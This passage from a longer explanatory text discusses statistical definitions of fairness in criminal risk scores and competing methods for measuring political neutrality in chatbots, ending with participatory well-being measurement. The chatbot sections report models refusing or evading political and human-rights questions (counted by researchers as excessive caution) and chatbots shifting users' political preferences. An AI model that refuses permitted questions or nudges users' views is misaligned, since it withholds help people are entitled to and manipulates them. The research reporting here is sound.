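In the second row, the tool misses more than four-fifths of the reoffenders in the first group. Chouldechova found a similar trade-off for COMPAS. Lowering Black defendants' false-positive rate to the white level while keeping predictive values equal would raise their false-negative rate from 28 to around 70 per cent. She thinks the third approach may be the best one in some cases. A court could follow it by setting a different cut-off for each race, though many people would consider that unfair in itself.

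How much a gap in error rates matters depends on how the label is used. If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence, people in the first group who would never reoffend serve 2.7 months more on average than similar people in the second. But Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. There, a mistaken high-risk label may benefit the person labeled, and the group with more false negatives has the stronger case that it is treated unfairly.

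### A related theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability, without any cut-off between high and low. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 60 per cent of the people with a score of 0.6 reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
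- Balance for the positive class: reoffenders have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in each group.

If scores are calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let a be the average score of the reoffenders and b the average score of everyone else. Then

pa + (1 − p)b = p

which rearranges to

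b/(1 − a) = p/(1 − p)

If a and b are the same in two groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect. In that case a is 1 and b is 0, so the left side is 0/0 and does not constrain p.

A tool can therefore meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if one of these two cases nearly holds. Their theorem applies to human judges as much as to software. When base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions but may still fail to. Giving everyone the same score would then satisfy them all, but it wouldn't help a court distinguish between defendants.

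The same two exceptions remove the conflict in Chouldechova's equation. The equation also allows another exception, a tool that never wrongly labels anyone high risk. Such a tool has a PPV of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, even if it misses many reoffenders.

ProPublica covered this research in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. In that headline, ProPublica assumed that unequal error rates are a form of bias, which Northpointe denied. The theorems show that some gap is inevitable without showing that every gap is unfair.

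Developers who don't choose a definition of fairness usually end up satisfying one anyway. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt showed in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings, ordinary machine learning produces scores that are calibrated in each group, even without a fairness constraint. As the scores approach the best possible, they violate other standard criteria more strongly.

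People who want both calibration and equal error rates could also accept a weaker version of one. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score satisfies. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. But it isn't enough for someone who thinks a score of 0.6 must mean the same probability for everyone.

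### Arrests and crimes

ProPublica counted a new arrest as reoffending, in line with Northpointe's user guide. Chouldechova warns that this could distort every comparison. According to FBI figures she cites, the police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some people with no new arrest had probably committed another crime.

The error matters most if the police catch one group's offenders more often. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest 300 of them in the first group and 200 in the second. The recorded base rates are then 30 and 20 per cent, although the true rate is 40 per cent in both groups.

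Judged by these arrest records, a tool that predicted arrests perfectly would satisfy predictive parity, equal error rates and calibration. Yet it would label 300 people high risk in the first group and 200 in the second for the same behaviour. A tool that predicted crimes perfectly would seem biased when judged by the same records, because people who committed crimes but were not arrested would count as false positives. Its false-positive rate would be 100 out of 700 (14 per cent) in the first group and 200 out of 800 (25 per cent) in the second.

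Arrests are a flawed indicator of crime, just as health costs are a flawed indicator of need. Anyone who cares about crime rather than arrests has reason to want a better indicator, whichever definition of fairness they prefer. But even with a perfect record of crimes, the definitions would still conflict unless the true base rates were equal across groups.

The recorded base rates in Broward County, 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones, may also be wrong because of how ProPublica put together its data on reoffending within two years. Barenstein (2019) reported an important problem with this process in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*.

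### Whether argument can rule out some definitions

Argument can sometimes settle a disagreement about how to define fairness, even when more facts cannot. Statistical parity, for example, requires a tool to label the same share of each group high risk. If 50 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another reoffend, a tool that labelled exactly those people high risk would violate statistical parity. Few people would call that tool's predictions unfair, so statistical parity is a poor general requirement for predictions. An employer or a university may still have reasons to want to accept the same share of each group's applicants.

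In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) uses the same kind of argument against nearly all the criteria. He imagines that each person receives a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads and then enters one of two rooms at random. An observer predicts heads for every coin marked above 0.5 and tails for the rest. For simplicity, he assumes that the coins land heads at exactly the marked rates.

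| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The observer ignores the rooms, and nobody could make better predictions, so it is hard to see how anyone is treated unfairly because of their room. Yet the predictions violate ten of the eleven criteria that Brian Hedden considers, including equal error rates and predictive parity. The error rates differ because the coins in room A have biases further from 0.5, which makes them easier to predict. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not explain the violations.

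Only calibration within groups is satisfied, because the share of coins that land heads matches the probability marked on them. For example, 9 of the 12 coins marked 0.75 land heads. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten criteria is necessary for fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues against treating equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness.

Hedden's claim concerns only predictions, and a court can still use fair predictions to make unjust decisions. He accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, for instance that a tool relies on a stand-in for race. He also doubts that calibration is sufficient for fairness. If a tool gives everyone in the group with a 50 per cent base rate a score of 0.5 and everyone in the 20 per cent group a score of 0.2, it is perfectly calibrated. A court with a cut-off of 0.4 would then label everyone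 in the first group high risk and nobody in the second.

Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that each coin's marking describes that coin alone, but most predictions about people rely on data from other, similar people. They think this difference matters morally, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for defendants. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they concede that the criteria are not necessary for every automated system.

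Hedden's paper partly answers this. He also considers predictions of ordinary behaviour, such as failing to repay a loan, and imagines assigning the people to the two rooms at random. The predictions' error rates could still differ between the rooms without anyone suffering because of their room, so the argument doesn't depend on coins. But Hedden acknowledges a difference between race and a randomly assigned room, which is that race can already have affected where people live, how often the police stop them and what their records contain.

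His argument refutes the claim that equal error rates are always necessary for fairness, because one clear counterexample is enough. It gives a court less guidance about defendants in Broward County, where people disagree about whether the tool's inputs are fair.

### Deriving a formula from a conception of fairness

People can also start from what fairness is for. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes a two-step method for choosing metrics to assess the effects of an AI system. An assessor first picks a conception (the paper's term for a systematized concept) and justifies it by what the concept is supposed to do in that setting, then works out which measurable quantities matter under that conception.

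Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's first example starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that social and economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged members of society as much as possible. Suppose a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. Under statistical parity, it would have to lend to the same share of each group. If that share were 35 in every 100 applicants, but only 20 in every 100 from a poor group could repay, at least 15 of those 35 borrowers would default. They cite simulations in which such defaults left poorer groups worse off than fewer loans would have.

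In lending, a false positive is a loan that the borrower cannot repay, and the simulations suggest that this is by far the most costly outcome. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore favour equal false-positive rates. In medical diagnosis, a missed illness may do the most harm, so the same conception could favour comparing false-negative rates. For hiring, they turn to Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, which calls for checking whether an applicant's social background affects her chances.

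The step from Rawls to equal false-positive rates is the weakest part of the derivation. Rawls's principle concerns how well off the poorest people are, and a bank could equalize the rates by making more bad loans to the richer group, which would help nobody. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think equalizing the rates will very likely help the worst-off group. If it doesn't, they say, the bank should aim directly at improving that group's finances.

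Their second example, from work by Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi, concerns insurance. Suppose two groups of equal size have average expected claims of £300 and £600 a year per person. Under chance solidarity, people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck, so the average premiums are £300 and £600. The matching metric is a version of predictive parity, which requires people who pay the same premium to have the same expected claims, whichever group they belong to. Under risk solidarity, everyone shares all risks, so people in both groups pay £450. An assessor would instead check whether premiums are equal and whether everyone can afford them.

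| Conception | Premiums | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Chance solidarity | £300 and £600 | Equal expected claims for equal premiums |
| Risk solidarity | £450 for everyone | Equal and affordable premiums |

Many countries apply risk solidarity to health insurance, while car insurers generally use chance solidarity. The derivation gives a reason for each metric, which is better than choosing the one that makes a system look best, but an assessor still has to choose the conception. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take the Rawlsian account from earlier work that did not defend it, and they acknowledge that the least advantaged might do better if others subsidized more of their risk. They expect disputes between conceptions to remain difficult in practice and recommend that assessors state which one they adopted and why.

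An assessor may also need several conceptions of fairness at once. An employer who gave out jobs by lottery would give every applicant an equal chance and select equally from each group, but most applicants would still think the employer should consider their merits.

### Each definition needs different records

Listing several metrics side by side works only if someone has collected the data for all of them.

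| Definition | What someone must record for each group |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Every prediction |
| Predictive parity | Outcomes for people with a positive prediction |
| Equal error rates | Outcomes for everyone, including those with a negative prediction |
| Benefit to the worst-off group | People's circumstances before and after the decision |
| Causal fairness | What influences the decision, and what influences those things in turn |

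A bank can easily check predictive parity because it knows which borrowers repaid, but it can't calculate its false-positive rate from the same records. That rate is the number of borrowers who defaulted divided by the number of all applicants who would have defaulted, including those the bank rejected. Suppose 10 of 100 borrowers default. If 20 of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the rate is 10 out of 30, or 33 per cent. If 80 would have, it is 10 out of 90, or 11 per cent. The bank can't tell these cases apart by analysing the 100 loans, so it can't check the metric that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend for it. It could find out by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally reject, but some of them would end up with debts they couldn't pay.

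Courts have the same difficulty when they keep a defendant in jail, since nobody can observe what she would have done if released.

Testing whether a decision meets a causal definition of fairness requires assumptions about how race affects the other variables, as well as a table of scores, races and arrests. Course notes from the University of Toronto define a decision as causally fair if changing only a person's protected attribute, such as race, while holding her own choices fixed, would not change the decision.

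Before ProPublica's investigation, researchers had hardly tested American risk scores for racial bias. In 2013 Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh examined 19 methods for predicting reoffending, and Desmarais found no substantial set of American studies on racial bias. "The data do not exist," she told ProPublica. Northpointe could check predictive parity on ProPublica's data because Broward County had kept each defendant's score, race and later arrests. If the sheriff's office had not recorded race, neither side could have tested its definition of fairness.

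## Competing measures of political neutrality in language models

Evaluators who test chatbots for political neutrality define it differently and ask different questions, and either difference can make two tests disagree. In the COMPAS dispute, by contrast, both sides worked from the same records and could check each other's figures.

"Political bias" usually means a lack of neutrality, so measuring it requires a definition of neutrality. Measuring it matters partly because chatbots can change people's political views. In an experiment described in *Large language models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (2025), voters who discussed political issues with a chatbot became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preferences.

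### Questionnaires with fixed answers

The simplest method is to give a model a political quiz written for people. The Political Compass, for example, presents a list of statements to agree or disagree with, and places each respondent on an economic scale and a social one. The quiz's designers decide which answers count as left or right. A model is neutral by this standard if it scores near the centre.

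A test's political centre depends on whose politics its statements come from. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes a test that used statements from Danish candidate quizzes of 2022 and 2026. A model in the centre of Danish politics could easily be left of centre in the United States.

Critics object that models answer such questions inconsistently and that small changes in wording can alter the result, as Johnson found when she asked PaLM about religion. An evaluator can average over many wordings, but the quiz still makes a model choose a side when it might otherwise have described both. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used such quizzes and called them an imperfect proxy, partly because they don't show how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation.

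An average can also hide strong views. If a model scores −8 on taxes and +8 on immigration, its average is 0, the same as a model with no view on either. *Large language models are often politically extreme* compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models' small overall leanings came from extreme views that cancelled each other out.

### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

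OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests cover too little of what people ask. Its test has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. One of the five is neutral, two are mildly slanted, and two are emotionally charged, with one liberal and one conservative prompt in each pair. In the charged conservative prompt on immigration, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

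OpenAI defines political bias by five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint on political grounds
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for just one
- refusing to discuss a political question without a valid reason.

OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model scores each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above 0. The score does not indicate political direction, so an answer that endorses a wealth tax could get the same score as one that denounces it.

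OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all responses, including those unrelated to politics. If one response in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01 per cent of all responses would equal 10 per cent of the political ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions.

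Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses a different standard, even-handedness, which means that people on opposing sides should get equally good help. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair requesting the same kind of work, such as an essay, story or joke, from two political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that defends one party's health policy in three detailed paragraphs and the other's in a few bullet points gets a low score.

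| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic regards the top four models as about equal. It ran Claude with its usual system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins), which told Claude to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect the results, so GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to this difference.

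Both companies used their own models as graders. GPT-5 graded a subsample for Anthropic and agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time in a similar exercise. But AI judges can agree and still share a fault. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), for example, found that models frequently classified neutral news articles as left-leaning.

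### Asking readers

In *AI's Political Architecture* (2025), the political scientist Andrew Hall objects to self-grading, partly because AI graders often disagree with ordinary Americans about which answers are slanted. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), he and two colleagues instead treat an answer as neutral if readers see no slant in it. They put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans, who made about 18 judgements each.

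Readers saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Elon Musk's company xAI had the second-largest perceived slant, although it advertises its models as unbiased. Readers' average ratings of models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. When Westwood and colleagues told models to take a neutral stance, readers saw less slant.

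The agreement between parties is good evidence that the slant isn't just a Republican impression. But readers can miss a slant they share, and if American opinion moved left, the same answers would look more neutral.

In June 2026 the Washington Post reused these questions on newer models. The Post limited answers to 30 words, and a reporter marked whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80 per cent for GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arya, a model marketed as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers. OpenAI and Google told the Post they could not reproduce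 its one-sided results.

### A standard set by a government

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", as Schaul reports. It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless a user asks for them or can easily see them.

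The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed in December 2025 with a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It directs vendors seeking federal contracts to measure political bias in their models and disclose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. The memorandum is due to lapse in December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

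Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A vendor that can choose its own test has a reason to pick one that its model does well on. For example, xAI could cite Grok's score of 96 per cent for even-handedness and leave out what readers thought of its answers.

| Instrument | What counts as neutral | What evaluators observe | Whose judgement | What it cannot detect |
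|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political quiz | A position near the centre | Agreement with fixed statements | The quiz's designers | How a model answers when it need not choose |
| OpenAI | Absence of five faults | Answers to about 500 prompts | GPT-5 thinking | Which side a biased answer favours |
| Anthropic | Equal help for both sides | 1,350 pairs of answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Whether two equally strong essays are equally accurate |
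| Westwood and colleagues | No slant that readers see | Comparisons of answers on 30 topics | 10,007 Americans | Slant that readers share or miss |
| Washington Post | Arguments from both sides | Answers of up to 30 words | A reporter | A preference for one of the two sides |
| US order and memorandum | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Evidence that vendors disclose | Often the vendor | Slant that the vendor's chosen test misses |

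### One question through every test

One of Westwood and colleagues' questions was whether the United States should abolish or keep the death penalty. Suppose three chatbots respond to it. The first declines to discuss the subject. The second gives the main arguments on each side, such as deterrence and the risk of executing an innocent person, without choosing between them. The third reports only that most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, according to Gallup, and that the states are divided on its use.

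Anthropic's test requires a pair of requests instead of a single question. Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of abolition, another asks for one in favour of retention, and each chatbot gives both users the answer it gave before. The verdicts below are inferred from the published criteria, since no evaluator has scored these three answers.

| Instrument | Refusal | Balanced answer | Factual answer |
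|---|---|---|---|
| Political quiz | No score | No score | No score |
| OpenAI | Bad, unless there is a valid reason | Good | Doubtful, because it may count as one-sided |
| Anthropic | Bad | Mixed, because neither user gets the essay | Bad, because it ignores both requests |
| Westwood and colleagues | Probably no slant | Good | Depends on the reader |
| Washington Post | Neither side present | Good | Right-leaning, if the poll counts as an argument |
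| US order and memorandum | Unclear | Probably good | Truthful, but perhaps not neutral |

The balanced answer does best overall, but a quiz can't record it. An evaluator would have to make the chatbot agree or disagree, and would then be scoring a different answer.

The factual answer is the hardest to score. Each sentence is true, but a reader who opposes the death penalty may wonder why the chatbot mentioned its popularity and not the people courts have wrongly condemned. Scorers also disagree about answers that don't do what the user asked. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the GPT-5 grader sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer was helpful in tone and neutral but did not engage with the request.

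### Why models change places

Google's models did best in both the reader ratings and the Post's test, and Gemini had the highest score for even-handedness. Other models' rankings varied considerably between measures.

In one case, the difference in rankings must come from the standard, because Anthropic used the same prompts and grader to measure both even-handedness and how often each model acknowledged opposing views. Llama 4 ranked last on even-handedness but fourth on acknowledging opposing views, which it did in 31 per cent of its answers. That put it ahead of Gemini, which ranked first on even-handedness. A model can be even-handed without acknowledging opposing views if it writes two equally forceful essays, neither of which mentions a counterargument.

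Grok also ranks differently on the two measures. Hall reports that readers rated it the most left-leaning when he and his colleagues repeated their study with models released by late summer 2025. A few months later, it ranked second for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. The different standards could explain this, because a model may express left-leaning opinions when asked directly and still argue equally well for either side on request. But the two teams also used different prompts, and Anthropic ran Grok with Grok's own system prompt, so the cause is unclear.

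*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that almost reverses the readers' first ranking of OpenAI and DeepSeek. On questions of political opinion, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several reasonable views in 99.3 per cent of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21 per cent. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and in a small check its labels matched those of human annotators only 75 per cent of the time. The two rankings are also not directly comparable, because Westwood and colleagues averaged several models from each company.

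The system prompt may also have contributed. Schaul notes that Westwood and colleagues used the same one as the Post, apart from a longer word limit. The prompt told models to write at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old and not to give "the essay" a title. A LessWrong post, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* (2026), tested the prompt's effect by repeating the Post's experiment and removing one condition after another.

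| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word "essay" may matter because people expect essays to argue for one side, though the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error. The "fringe" questions included whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The replication kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans the right-leaning one.

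Removing the system prompt changed how the models answered, which is a matter of sampling. Dropping the fringe questions is less clearly a matter of sampling, because someone who thinks a neutral chatbot should be neutral only about live disputes has a reason to drop them, but anyone who thinks it should present every position fairly has a reason to keep them.

The post then applied a stricter standard to the same answers from the final row, counting an answer as leaning left if it preferred the left-leaning arguments or did not seriously consider the right-leaning ones. By this standard, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left, compared with the 15.8 per cent that had offered only left-leaning arguments. Claude Opus 4.8's figure rose from 0 to 29.5 per cent. The stricter standard raised GPT-5.5's figure by 57 points, nearly as much as the 64 points by which changing the conditions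 had lowered it.

AI judges did most of this scoring, with spot checks by the post's author, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain gaps this large. These choices changed the size of the gap, but Claude remained more balanced than GPT-5.5 throughout.

### Whether full neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Their first reason is that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too. This is a good objection to quizzes that treat the centre as neutral. It applies less to a chatbot that describes several positions without adopting any, though someone still has to choose which positions to include.

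They also argue that inaction favours the stronger side. This is plausible when a country stays out of a war between unequal neighbours, but less convincing when a chatbot declines to discuss the death penalty, since the user can easily look elsewhere.

Finally, nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer and the intentions of a developer are both uncertain. Uncertainty about intentions is a problem for the American order, which forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements. An agency can observe that a model leans left but may be unable to tell whether its developer meant it to.

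Fisher and colleagues still think neutrality is worth pursuing, because it can be a matter of degree. They propose eight ways of approximating it. Four concern single answers:

- refusing to answer
- giving related information without answering directly
- presenting all reasonable views
- labelling an answer as slanted.

Three approaches to political neutrality apply to a whole system. It can treat all users alike, mirror each user's politics, or publish its own leanings. Another approach is to have many models with different leanings, so that users can compare them or choose among them.

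Refusing to answer treats viewpoints equally but may keep people from learning their rights. Presenting every reasonable view gives users more information but can overwhelm them. Publishing a description of a model's leanings helps people choose a model, though it can still influence users who know about its slant.

These methods do not all have the same goal. A chatbot that mirrors each user's politics treats users less alike, and OpenAI would mark it down for amplifying their views. So "closer to neutral" has no single meaning until someone chooses a method. Fisher and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe the approximations as different forms of neutrality and expect the best choice to vary with context.

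### When balance conflicts with accuracy

A chatbot can mislead people by presenting a weak view as equal to a strong one. In 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that each person must decide. Google quickly corrected this. Hall uses the case to argue that neutrality and truth are different goals, and that a model should tell users when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one view.

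Some tests reward balance even where their designers might not want it. In the Post's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for military conquest, which counted towards its record of presenting both sides. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so demanding balance on them would treat facts and basic rights as matters of opinion. Anthropic's criterion requires the strength of evidence to match in both essays, but if the evidence for one side is much weaker, a model can meet it only by exaggerating one case or underselling the other.

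Fisher and colleagues made the opposite choice for universal human rights. They wrote questions based on the United Nations declaration and decided in advance that a model should answer them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead presented several views 68.8 per cent of the time and avoided the question 16.7 per cent of the time. Fisher and colleagues counted both as excessive caution, although the same behavior would have earned the model credit on a question about taxes.

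OpenAI and Anthropic try to avoid false balance by expecting balance only on some questions. OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic wants several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Westwood and colleagues chose topics that mostly depend on values and that facts can't resolve, so their readers were less likely to mistake facts for slant. These limits are sensible, but to apply them, someone has to decide which questions are open.

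Tariffs show how hard that can be. The LessWrong post says there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to be harmful, so a chatbot that criticizes them may just be reporting the facts. Economists can estimate how much a steel tariff raises prices and how many steelworkers' jobs it saves. But a voter who accepts both estimates may still support the tariff because she cares more about the steel towns than about cheaper cars. The chatbot's score then depends on whether the grader treats the question as settled, in which case including her view counts as false balance, or as open, in which case omitting it counts as bias.

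## Ways to set and report a contested standard

An evaluator who grades a chatbot's answer about tariffs has to decide whether the question is still open, and some readers will object either way. Statisticians who weigh autonomy against mood and courts that pick a definition of fairness face the same problem. None of them can avoid setting a standard, but they can choose who helps set it and how much of the disagreement to report.

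### Alexandrova's three rules

Alexandrova proposes three rules for research on mixed claims. They are meant to guard against the two dangers she calls imposition and inattention.

One rule is to uncover the value judgements in methods and measures. Sometimes a single sentence in a journal article is enough, stating that the study takes well-being to be a favourable balance of emotions. This is harder when researchers have no definition to state. Some measure child well-being with an index of infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics. None of them thinks child well-being consists of these statistics, but they usually don't say what it is. Alexandrova thinks they should be able to define it at least in outline. They should also acknowledge that other definitions exist, and that the choice between them is partly about values, not just convenience. However,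 stating a definition doesn't protect people who reject it.

The next rule is to check whether people who disagree about values can all accept a result. The best measures of child well-being are meant to capture conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to others. If they do, people who equate well-being with pleasure, with satisfaction or with objective goods can accept them without settling their dispute. Alexandrova calls this objectivity "on the cheap", though researchers may have to collect several kinds of data to establish it.

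Her example of a result that fails this check is the plateau Kahneman and Deaton found for emotional well-being but not for life evaluation. The example is weaker now that Killingsworth has found no plateau in the average with a better instrument. A result can therefore seem to depend on values when the real problem is a poor questionnaire, and researchers should rule that out before asking the public to debate what matters in life.

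Alexandrova's remaining rule is to consult the people concerned when a result depends on values. Between 2010 and 2012 the UK's Office for National Statistics published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public whether the set was complete and had the right balance of objective and subjective measures. The final measure included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, as well as life expectancy and education. The office dealt with the experts' disagreement by including as many items as it practically could. A longer list is less likely to omit something important, but it doesn't show whether the country is better off if life expectancy rises while life satisfaction falls.

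The office collected responses through an online questionnaire, so it heard from people who chose to reply. Alexandrova would prefer something closer to a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of the public hears from experts and discusses a question in small groups with a trained moderator. She would include scholars of well-being, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who will use it and a sample of the people it will affect. They would choose their own voting rules and try to agree on a definition. The choice of rule could decide the outcome, as it did for the three chatbot answers. She admits that such exercises are "expensive, difficult to realize and uncertain in their fruitfulness".

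### Defining "thriving" with a charity

Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, describe a consultation they helped run and argue that researchers can deal with a thick concept in three ways: redefine it as a technical term, make the value judgement themselves and defend it, or settle it through a legitimate political process. A technical definition may be fine for theoretical work far from any application. Researchers can reasonably rely on their own judgement when a result holds under any definition. Alexandrova and Fabian favour the political process for research that will shape policy.

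They distinguish this from merely claiming to be democratic. Some economists call life satisfaction a democratic measure because it lets people judge their lives by whatever they consider important, but nobody asked those people whether the measure fairly represents their views about well-being.

Alexandrova and Fabian's own method is co-production, in which researchers share power and responsibility with other stakeholders when they define a thick concept and develop its measures. They expect members of the public to know what the concept means in their own lives, researchers to know about theories and scales, and service providers to know what will work in practice. All three groups can comment on every stage.

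They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that gives emergency grants, helps people apply for welfare benefits and campaigns against poverty. The charity wanted to know what thriving means for people in financial hardship and whether its work helped them to thrive. The project had five stages:

1. Turn2us sent a survey to its clients through its newsletter and received 1,550 responses. It asked what thriving meant to them and what other people misunderstood about it.
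2. A working group gave equal representation to people who had experienced financial insecurity, the charity's staff and academics. Its members carried out 23 interviews, and each of them interviewed at least one person from each of the other two groups.
3. The academics identified themes in the interviews, and the whole group debated and revised them until it agreed on a theory.
4. The charity's board commented on the theory, and then 12 more people with experience of hardship examined it at a workshop.
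5. Turn2us sent the final report to its newsletter readers in a second survey, asking for their endorsement.

Turn2us' *Thriving* (2021) presents the resulting concept as a tree. The roots are material needs and the soil is justice, which together are the means of thriving. The trunk and branches are the process by which people grow in their own ways, and the leaves and flowers are the outcomes. On this view, a grant that pays an electricity bill gives someone part of the means to thrive but doesn't show that she is thriving.

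*A Coproduced Theory of Thriving* (Fabian, Alexandrova and Cinamon-Nair, 2021) names four co-production partners in the working group. The project paid its co-production partners the equivalent of the London living wage for their time and planned to credit them as co-authors. The group's chair drew up a "social contract" to keep discussions respectful and stop anyone from dominating them.

One practical conflict was over how to measure thriving. Turn2us had found that detailed surveys of people's capabilities were too burdensome for someone desperate for money, while standard well-being questions barely registered the effects of its help. The partners planned different measures for different activities instead of a single one. This is sensible as long as nobody has to compare the activities, but if the charity had to cut either its grants or its benefits advice, it would need a common way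 to judge them.

The project shows that co-production is feasible, as Alexandrova and Fabian set out to establish. When they wrote, the group had a definition and some possible questions, but not a fully validated scale. They report a consensus rather than a dispute in which one side had to give way, so the case provides little evidence of how well the method would work in a serious conflict over values.

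### Objections to co-production

Co-production may leave out some of the people it is supposed to represent. The newsletter reached people already in touch with Turn2us, and the charity recruited partners who had time for long discussions. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that the surveys made the project more representative, while the small group gave it depth. This is a reasonable compromise, but people asked to endorse a finished report have little chance to propose a different one. At the workshop, most suggestions concerned the theory's wording and presentation. The theory may have suited the newcomers, or they may have seen it too late to change its substance.

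Groups that have chosen different definitions are also difficult to compare. Suppose the care home's east wing gives mood and autonomy equal weight, while the west wing gives mood a weight of 0.8. If programme P has the same effects in both wings, the east wing will report a gain of 1.5 and the west wing a gain of 3.0.

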